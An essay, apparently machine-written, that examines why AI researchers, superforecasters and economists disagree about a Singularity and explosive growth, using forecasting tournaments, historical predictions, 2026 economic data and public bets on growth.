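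In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, the present world is deeply flawed, a radical break is coming, and people will live on afterwards in new and better bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil are machines.

The resemblance to religion is strongest in Kurzweil's account, which ends with people merging with their technology. Kurzweil denies that this is a faith and says it follows from measured trends. Other versions of the Singularity fit the religious pattern less well. Vinge thought it might end in human extinction rather than salvation, and the economists who model explosive growth predict higher output and often lower wages. Comparing texts can show that they share a storyline, but not why people believe it. To show that religious habits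 of thought play a part, researchers would need evidence about the believers, such as whether a religious upbringing makes people more likely to expect a Singularity.

The evidence on fiction's influence is mostly anecdotal. In Vinge's novels, AI improves itself until it becomes godlike almost at once. The economics writer Noah Smith, a fan of the novels, reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on this sort of event. The novels may be the source of the idea, or the novels and the discussions may both draw on the statistician I. J. Good. Familiarity through fiction is also not enough to make people expect something, since few science fiction readers expect to see faster-than-light travel.

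News coverage and trust in prominent technologists are hard to separate, because much of the news reports technologists' predictions. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's poll read a statement about what many AI researchers think just before rating the likelihood of a fast takeoff, so some of those who rated it very likely were probably taking the researchers' word for it. The poll had no comparison group that hadn't read the statement, so it can't be used to estimate how many.

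Selection within online communities could reinforce all of these influences. People who find the argument for an intelligence explosion convincing join forums about it, while those who find it silly leave or never join. Newcomers then find a near-consensus and may assume it came from open debate. The overestimates that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found are consistent with people having friends and coworkers who mostly agree with them, though the researchers didn't test that explanation directly.

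Views within these communities vary, however. Two researchers at Epoch AI, Erdil and a colleague named Matthew, recorded a discussion of why their expected dates for major milestones, such as sustained GDP growth above 5%, differed by a factor of two or three. In November 2026, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, debated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, and both agreed that this was not a huge difference. Even 20% would probably seem high to most economists. Members of a community can therefore disagree widely by their own standards while their views cover only part of the range found outside it.

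### Habits that may mislead sceptics

Surroundings and habits also shape what sceptics believe. Every economist working today trained during a period of steady growth near 2% a year that has lasted over a century. According to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, many economists treat the steady growth since the Second World War as the safest basis for a forecast. It also describes the profession's preference for simple models of things economists can already observe, which makes full automation of cognitive work look too speculative to analyse.

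A century of steady growth is real evidence that the economy can absorb powerful technologies without growing much faster, so relying on it isn't irrational. But in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu used a longer record to argue that growth had accelerated enormously with farming and again with industry, so a further acceleration would be in keeping with history. He added that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates.

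A rough calculation shows how much the choice of record matters. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without the event, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next m years is

m/(n + m + 1)

World output has never grown by more than 15% in a year, as far as anyone knows. A simple rule based on the number of past years without such growth would have given a forecaster in 2022 a 28% chance of seeing it in the next 78 years, if the forecaster counted only the previous 200 years. Counting 10,000 years would have given 0.8%. The shorter record gives the higher chance because it contains fewer years without such growth. The rule is crude because it treats every year alike and ignores both the long acceleration in growth and AI. But two people who apply it to the same history, starting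 from different dates, can reach starting beliefs that differ by a factor of more than 30.

Professional caution likewise has both a drawback and a benefit. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that everyone can trust the verdict. This can delay agreement for decades. In 1896, the chemist Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. But the same caution allows science to produce findings strong enough to persuade people who started with very different opinions.

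By this standard, an economist is right not to present 30% growth as an established result, but would be wrong to treat an outcome as very unlikely just because nobody has established it. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey did not make this mistake about rapid AI progress, but the charts of past growth they saw may have anchored their growth forecasts.

### What the origin of a belief can show

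None of these explanations shows that a belief is false. A person may have first read about the intelligence explosion in a novel, accepted it because their friends did, and still be right. Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on facts about software and chips, not on why people believe it can.

An explanation of why people expect a Singularity can weaken the case for one. If they would expect it whether or not it was coming, their expectation is no evidence either way. The public's expectation of superhuman AI is therefore weak evidence about AI itself. Similarly, if 69 economists all start from the same chart of past growth, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 69 independent forecasters.

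Relying on experts is often reasonable, too. Hardly anyone can check an estimate of the returns to research, just as few patients can check a diagnosis. But the experts need to be experts on the question at hand. AI researchers know a great deal about what their systems can do, and a layperson who believes them on this is using good evidence. Building AI gives them no special insight into how quickly hospitals will adopt it or what households will buy when software is nearly free, and economists know more about those questions. Someone can consistently trust AI researchers about capabilities and economists about growth, and so hold a dramatic view of AI alongside a fairly ordinary growth forecast.

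The remaining claim, that AI research speeds itself up, is the hardest to take on trust. The people who can best observe this work at AI companies, which keep much of the evidence secret and have the most to gain if others believe the claim.

Some people who take a Singularity seriously, from Moravec to Davidson, have also built models of it, and quantitative work may have led some of them to the belief. But a modeller can also start with a strong hunch and pick the parameters that support it. One sign that a modeller hasn't done this is publishing versions that point the other way, as Whitfill and Wu did when they got opposite answers about computing power from the same data.

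### The 2022 tournament

Long, careful argument should bring people closer together if they hold these views only because they have never heard the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with a four-month tournament of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, only some of whom specialised in AI. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good explanations.

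One question was whether world GDP in any year before 2100 would be more than 15% above the highest level of any earlier year. Because scoring the answers could take until 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for accurately predicting the forecasts of others, including the opposing group. This gave them a reason to learn the other side's best arguments.

According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the superforecasters' median began at 5% and the AI experts' at 25%. After months of discussion, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' was still 25%, so the gap had widened from fivefold to tenfold.

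The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reports the results of a survey that participants took after the tournament, with no reward for accuracy. Of the AI experts who answered it, only five had also answered the growth question during the tournament. When all 23 answered, their median was 5%. The survey also included a question about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same event, a year of growth above 15%.

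| Group | Tournament, start | Tournament, end | Later survey, by 2100 | Later survey, as "transformative AI" by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 3.8% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% | 5% | 15% |

Both groups' medians imply that an event is more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, which is impossible. Months of argument did not move the AI experts' median, but the different name and earlier date together tripled it. Most of them can't have had a firm view of the chance of explosive growth, and the words "transformative AI" probably brought to mind a picture of the future that "global real GDP" did not.

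Discussion also had different effects on the two groups' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. The superforecasters came to agree more with one another but did not move towards the experts. Only nine AI experts answered the question, so one or two people could account for much of the increase in their spread.

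### The follow-up study

The tournament covered dozens of topics, from pandemics to nuclear war, and its participants may not have had time to examine the arguments about AI properly. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second study in 2023 with 22 people, half of them very worried about AI and half sceptical. Their forecasts did not converge, although Asterisk reports that they each spent 20 to 80 hours on the study over two months and had to summarise the other side's main arguments in a way that the other side accepted.

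The study was about existential catastrophe, roughly human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, not economic growth. The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing political and public attention to the danger, which they would have noticed without the study. A person could expect explosive growth and no catastrophe, so the result bears only indirectly on the Singularity. But both sides could explain each other's views well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

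The two groups also seemed to start from different views of the world. The sceptics generally assumed that it changes slowly, while the worried participants thought first of what happened to other large animals when humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, so trust in other people's judgement matters to sceptics as well as believers.

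Even scientists who work together to settle a dispute often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, in which about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars had new experimental results to discuss, whereas nobody in the AI studies could run an experiment on the economy of 2100.

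### Weak evidence and different starting beliefs

The Asterisk essay, written by a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years, suggests that the stalemate persists because the arguments are weak. People begin with different beliefs about how likely explosive growth is, and weak evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Those starting beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it related to AI.

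The rule for updating a probability, Bayes' theorem, makes this precise. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

The same evidence can widen a disagreement even when both sides reason correctly. Suppose a new result is three times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. A sceptic who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which the result raises to 3 to 19, or about 14%. A believer who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, which rise to 3 to 3, or 50%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 36.

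Economic models are a good example of evidence that persuades nobody. Jones and Tonetti's model can produce either ordinary growth or an explosion, so a reader who already expects one of them can accept the whole paper without changing their mind. Calling an argument weak because it fails to persuade would be circular, as noted in the essay, but here the weakness is visible in the model itself, which allows both outcomes.

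The same difficulty arises in ordinary conversation. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* describes AI policy discussions in which someone eventually says "You don't get it" and has to go back and explain an entire worldview. People's positions depended mostly on starting beliefs that nobody had stated.

Different starting points can't fully explain the tournament results, however. If both groups had learned the same things and judged them equally informative, their odds should have changed by the same factor. The superforecasters' odds roughly halved, from 1:19 to 1:39. The same change would have lowered the AI experts' median from 25% to about 14%, but it did not drop, so the groups probably also disagreed about how informative the arguments were. Few AI experts answered the question, and medians can hide changes in individual forecasts, but the pattern is consistent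 with the confirmation-seeking that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann points to the same gap. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start with identical beliefs and know each other's current opinions and rationality. Each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. The assumption of identical starting beliefs is disputed, and it clearly fails here. Still, a superforecaster who respected the AI experts' judgement would normally have moved at least slightly towards their view after learning it, but the superforecasters' median moved away from it.

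*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which talking to an AI that offered facts tailored to each person's beliefs reduced those beliefs substantially and durably. This suggests that stubbornness isn't the main obstacle to changing people's minds, although psychologists long assumed that people who believe in conspiracy theories ignore facts because they want to believe. Expecting a Singularity is not a conspiracy theory, and the important difference is that nobody has decisive evidence about economic growth in 2050 comparable to the evidence for the Moon landings.

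Enough weak evidence should eventually produce agreement, but results on AI are rarely independent, and people disagree about what each one means for growth. Three independent results, each three times likelier under an explosion, would multiply the odds of one by 27. That would move the sceptic from 5% to 59% and bring the believer to 90%, and their disagreement would shift to what to do next. Both sides see a mathematical proof found by AI as strong evidence about capabilities, but a sceptic who expects bottlenecks would have predicted ordinary GDP growth alongside it.

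People also can't defer to whichever side has forecast better so far. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to views about long-range risks. Participants in the follow-up study looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

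## How earlier forecasts turned out

The target dates of some forecasts have already passed, and the results show where each side's reasoning went wrong, though they can't settle what the economy will look like in 2050. Forecasts of AI capabilities have fared very differently from forecasts of economic growth, so combining them into one score would be misleading.

### A date for infinity

The best-known forecast of a mathematical singularity came due on Friday, 13 November 2026. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in the journal *Science* with that date in its title. They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them:

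N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is population and t is the year. Because the power is close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The growth exponent p is about 2.01, almost exactly the value Kremer later derived from a theory of invention.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also suggested that a larger human population might grow faster than a smaller one because people communicate and can therefore cooperate against nature. In most other species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food.

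The curve fitted their data with a typical error of about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne, using only the population figures of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The table compares the formula with the estimates Kremer used up to 1980 and approximate modern figures after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
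|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.45 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For about three decades after 1960, the forecast was too low. The formula implied growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, but population was growing at about 2%. In 1987, the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

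By then the formula required growth of 3% a year, while actual growth had been slowing for decades. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared. The mechanism had begun to fail some thirty years before the total fell below the curve.

The exact day was a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper gave an error range of 5.5 years either way, or roughly May 2021 to May 2032. That range reflects only the uncertainty in estimating the date if population stays on the curve, not the possibility that population would leave it, as it did. The confidence intervals for the returns to AI research have the same limitation.

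Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Luis Rocha, a complexity scientist who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster's larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold families to just over two children, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes as possible means. Cohen attributes the formula's failure to people choosing to have fewer children.

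The hyperbola fitted two thousand years of data and predicted the next thirty years well, a better record than any growth model of AI has, but then it failed. A close fit to past acceleration therefore does not show that the cause of the acceleration will last. This is a reason to distrust extrapolations to a Singularity such as Roodman's, which reaches infinite output in 2047.

The population record doesn't rule out another acceleration in growth. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) suggests that AI could restore the broken link by letting money, instead of population growth, supply new researchers. That argument needs evidence about AI, because the population record can't support it.

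### Kurzweil on growth and on computing

Kurzweil rarely attached numbers to economic growth. The main exception is in the January 2001 version of his essay on accelerating returns, where he wrote that the economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, the rate policymakers then regarded as the fastest possible without inflation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checks this claim against US data. Between 2002 and 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic.

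It is slightly harsh to call this a failed forecast, because Kurzweil wrote about what the economy was "capable of". But the same essay said long-term growth would continue at a double-exponential rate, which means the percentage growth rate should have risen, and it did not. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but about seven years later the United States entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression. He omitted the 3.5% passage from later reprints, and the Foundation for American Innovation knows of no growth forecast by him since.

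In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He attributes this mainly to GDP leaving out the value of free digital products. To estimate that value, he multiplies the time Americans spend on Facebook by the minimum wage, which gives $287 billion for 2020. The same method gives more than $1 trillion a year for all social media.

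A trillion dollars was about 5% of US GDP in 2020, which is too little to make the claim about growth correct. If all of it had appeared over the previous 15 years, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, and growth would still have been well below 3.5%. The method probably exaggerates the gain too, because people spent hours a day watching television before social media existed, and GDP left out most of that value as well. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that if Kurzweil's explanation is right, even very advanced AI might not raise measured growth much.

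Kurzweil's forecasts about technology have fared better, though unevenly. He projected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's computing speed. That much computing cost about $150,000 at the 2023 prices Erdil and Besiroglu used. The comparison depends on how precise each calculation has to be, but he seems to have been too optimistic by a factor of about a hundred.

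Kurzweil's date for AI that can do everything a human can, 2029, looks much more reasonable. In January 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, the forecasting platform Metaculus predicted a strong form of artificial general intelligence by 2033, and AI has since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. If Kurzweil is roughly right about AI despite being wrong about the price of computing, better algorithms will have made up much of the difference. This would support Yudkowsky's complaint that a graph of computing power is a poor way to predict when AI will arrive.

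### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament, which failed to bring superforecasters and AI experts closer to agreement, can now be checked. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's first assessment, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these concerned AI milestones. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

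| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes of all four questions about language and mathematics surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but the experts had considered them two to four times as likely. The sample is small, and a single burst of progress in language models could explain all four outcomes.

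Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, though both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also overestimated how far the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall, and experts were again further off. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

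So the experts were more optimistic about technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Progress came faster than expected in software, which developers can copy at almost no cost, and slower than expected in equipment that companies have to finance and build. This difference matters for growth forecasts because an economic explosion would need rapid progress in both.

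Neither individual participants nor the groups' median forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Trend extrapolation can be hard to beat over three years and still be badly wrong over sixty. Von Foerster's curve, for example, predicted well for decades before it failed.

### Caplan's exam bet

After ChatGPT earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, the economist Bryan Caplan publicly bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett could choose the AI, which would get one attempt at each exam. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan explains that he was sceptical because of a base rate, his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver.

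Three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, which was above the 60 needed for an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said that he would not have been surprised by a C that year or a B within three years, and that he had expected an even chance of an A by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote, though he did not concede the bet and still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

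In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reports that he first thought his blog post about the exam had entered GPT-4's training data. A new midterm offered a better test, and GPT-4 earned an A on that too, with 74 points out of 90.

Caplan's base rate may be accurate for new technologies as a whole, but it doesn't account for anything specific to AI, such as how fast the models were improving. Always applying it would produce correct forecasts for most inventions but miss all the important ones. Still, an exam measures how well a system answers well-defined questions, not how much useful work it does in an office.

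Caplan changed his mind only about AI's capabilities. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wrote that Barnett seemed likely to win the first bet, and then made a second, this time against explosive growth by 2043. He argued that regulation, shortages and slow distribution would hold the economy back however good AI became.

### Eighteen months of surprises

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over about 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

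Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and he joined the LEAP forecasting panel that August. The table shows some of the forecasts he scored.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
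| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most, so other forecasters missed by even more.

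The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had expected such results, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

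Todd cites an assessment that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one, but the faster progress continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady, a low score often doubles at regular intervals, so after a rise from 2% to 4%, a forecaster should expect a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

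These results deserve somewhat less weight because Todd chose which forecasts to review, and many of them concern mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. The forecasts are also not independent. A general acceleration in AI progress would make nearly all of them wrong at once, so the misses are closer to one large error by many people than to a dozen separate ones. Todd's finding about company leaders covers only their predictions about what AI can do. Most of their predictions about growth and unemployment are not yet due.

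Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His only forecast that may prove too optimistic is that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026.

### Growth and productivity so far

US economic growth has been strong recently. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts real GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. The second quarter's annual rate was 2.2%.

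One quarter is a poor guide, however. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows the rate rising from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then falling to 0.2% by the fourth. The estimates are also revised. The first figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, and an earlier estimate of second-quarter growth, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), was only 1.5%. Compounding the latest figures for four quarters gives growth of about 2.2% over the year to September 2026, slightly below the recent average.

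The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a standard statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020. In that model, even a quarter at 5% would be within the normal range, but one at 10% would be far outside it.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better indicator of AI's effects because it excludes growth from people working more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) reports that it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported a first estimate of 3.6%. Over the whole year, productivity rose by a more ordinary 2.4%.

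Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019. This only brings growth back to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2%. The period began three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of the change. In manufacturing, productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

In the release, workers' pay fell to 52.7% of business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which fits the idea that machines are replacing workers. A rising share for capital was also one of the two positive results in Nordhaus's tests. But capital's share had been rising since about 2000, well before today's AI.

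Spending on AI has added to GDP, and faster investment was a main reason growth picked up in the third quarter. But Furman estimates that data-centre construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total, which is a small part of overall growth. Building a data centre adds to GDP just as building a hotel does, whether or not the AI inside later makes anyone more productive.

### Why ordinary growth in 2026 does not settle the matter

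Most forecasters have underestimated what AI can do, and no growth explosion has appeared. How much the lack of an explosion so far counts against a forecast of explosive growth in the 2030s depends on the path growth is supposed to take.

World growth is now 3%, which counts heavily against a smooth hyperbola. If output followed one with p = 2 and growth reached 30% in 2035, growth would already be nearly 9% in late 2026. For growth to rise smoothly from 3% to 30% by 2035, p would have to be about 4.5, far above anything the historical record suggests. Anyone who still expects 30% growth by 2035 has to believe that AI will change how the economy works, not just that the old acceleration will continue.

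In many of the models, growth takes off only once AI has automated a large share of all work. At the end of 2025, people used AI to help with about 6% of work tasks, and helping with a task is much less than automating it. The models' condition for explosive growth has not been met, so ordinary growth is little evidence of what would happen if it were. AI's success in mathematics doesn't change this, because mathematicians do only a tiny share of the world's work.

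AI capabilities arrived years earlier than most people expected, but AI use is low and economic growth did not come early. This suggests a long delay between what AI can do and its effect on the economy.

By a rough calculation, GDP alone should have told a believer in a later explosion very little. Suppose the believer put the chance that growth would still look ordinary in 2026 at 90%, and a sceptic put it at 99%. Ordinary growth should then lower a 25% belief in an explosion only to about 23%. For 2034, the believer might have put the chance of ordinary growth at only 30%, and seeing it would lower the 25% to about 9%.

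Forecasts with earlier dates are harder to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes a prediction by Elon Musk, made by early January 2026, that double-digit growth would arrive "within 12 to 18 months". That period ends by about the middle of 2027.

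## What a fair test would look like

Musk's prediction of double-digit growth by about mid-2027 is easier to check than most because it has a threshold and a rough deadline. But he gave no probability, and "growth" could mean growth over a full year or a single quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. The annualized quarterly figure can pass 10% in an ordinary rebound from a recession.

A fair test needs a quantity that someone already publishes or has agreed to measure, as well as a threshold and a date. Each side also has to state a probability, since someone who gave an event a 20% chance isn't refuted if it doesn't happen. The probabilities must differ enough for the result to favour one side. Both sides should accept the terms before anyone knows the result, or the loser can argue that the test used the wrong quantity.

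For capability, it is hard to find a forecast on which people differ enough. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario has a detailed description, a date and a panel to judge it, but economists, superforecasters and the public gave it average chances of only 13–18%, so the outcome will barely distinguish their forecasts. The trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete may work better. If that length keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 64-fold between the end of 2026 and mid-2028, compared with about sixfold at the earlier pace of a doubling every seven months.

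Research speed is harder to test because AI companies hold most of the data, and because overall progress comes from both better software and more chips. A one-off jump in speed when AI takes over the research could also look like an intelligence explosion at first. The test is whether the pace keeps rising afterwards. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months when AI takes over, and the stock of chips stays fixed. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, efficiency would be doubling every 1.5 months by the time it had improved 16-fold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the doubling time at that point would instead have lengthened to 20 months.

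The claim about GDP growth can be tested with the best public statistics, but it will probably take the longest to settle. People have also staked the most money on bets about it.

### The bet of August 2026

The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that the US economy will soon grow explosively. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they win if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

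The "previous peak" is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. In a steadily growing economy, this is the figure from four quarters before. The clause matters after a recession. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then recovered to 104 within a year, it would have grown by nearly 16% but be only 4% above the old peak, so the bet would continue.

Other clauses define what counts as growth. Dividing output by population removes growth that comes only from having more people, and the bettors agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. They use the Bureau of Economic Analysis's inflation-adjusted series. Choosing the United States also helps, because poorer countries can grow at double-digit rates by adopting technology that richer ones already have.

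The fast-growth side wins as soon as the Bureau publishes a qualifying figure. Otherwise the sceptics win when the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 appears, probably in early 2034. If growth over the peak is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the Bureau's third estimate, and later revisions don't change the result. A neutral arbiter would settle any dispute, such as one caused by the Bureau dropping the series. Nobody holds the stakes, so payment depends on the bettors' honour and reputations.

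The result could well be close. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US GDP grows by 15.4% a year. If the population grew by 0.5%, output per person would grow by 14.8%, just short of the threshold.

The bet's terms are an imperfect test of the wider dispute because, despite the document's title, they don't require AI to cause the growth. US output grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943 as factories turned to war production, and a similar mobilisation before 2034 could win the bet for the fast-growth side.

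Moll could also win the bet even if his view is wrong, because of the threshold and the deadline. He and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 11% a year from 2027 to 2033 would double income per person and refute that view, but MacAskill would still lose the bet. He would also lose if a boom began in 2035. A second bet with a 10% threshold and a deadline around 2040 would test Moll's stated position more directly.

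### What odds of 4 to 1 imply

If p is the probability of fast growth, a person who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

4p = 1 − p

This gives p = 20%, which the bet's terms call the "implied probability". But the calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable whether or not the economy booms. In a boom, the bettors would probably be much richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. The bet's adjustment for consumer prices doesn't solve this, because it only preserves what the money can buy.

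Let w be the value of a dollar in a boom compared with its value otherwise. The fast-growth side then breaks even when

4wp = 1 − p, so p = 1/(1 + 4w)

If money is worth half as much in a boom, w = 1/2 and p = 1/3. If it is worth a quarter as much, p = 1/2. The sceptics benefit too, because they would pay out only when money mattered less to them. With w = 1/2, a sceptic who thought fast growth had a 30% chance could still expect to come out ahead. The odds are therefore a poor guide to what either side believes.

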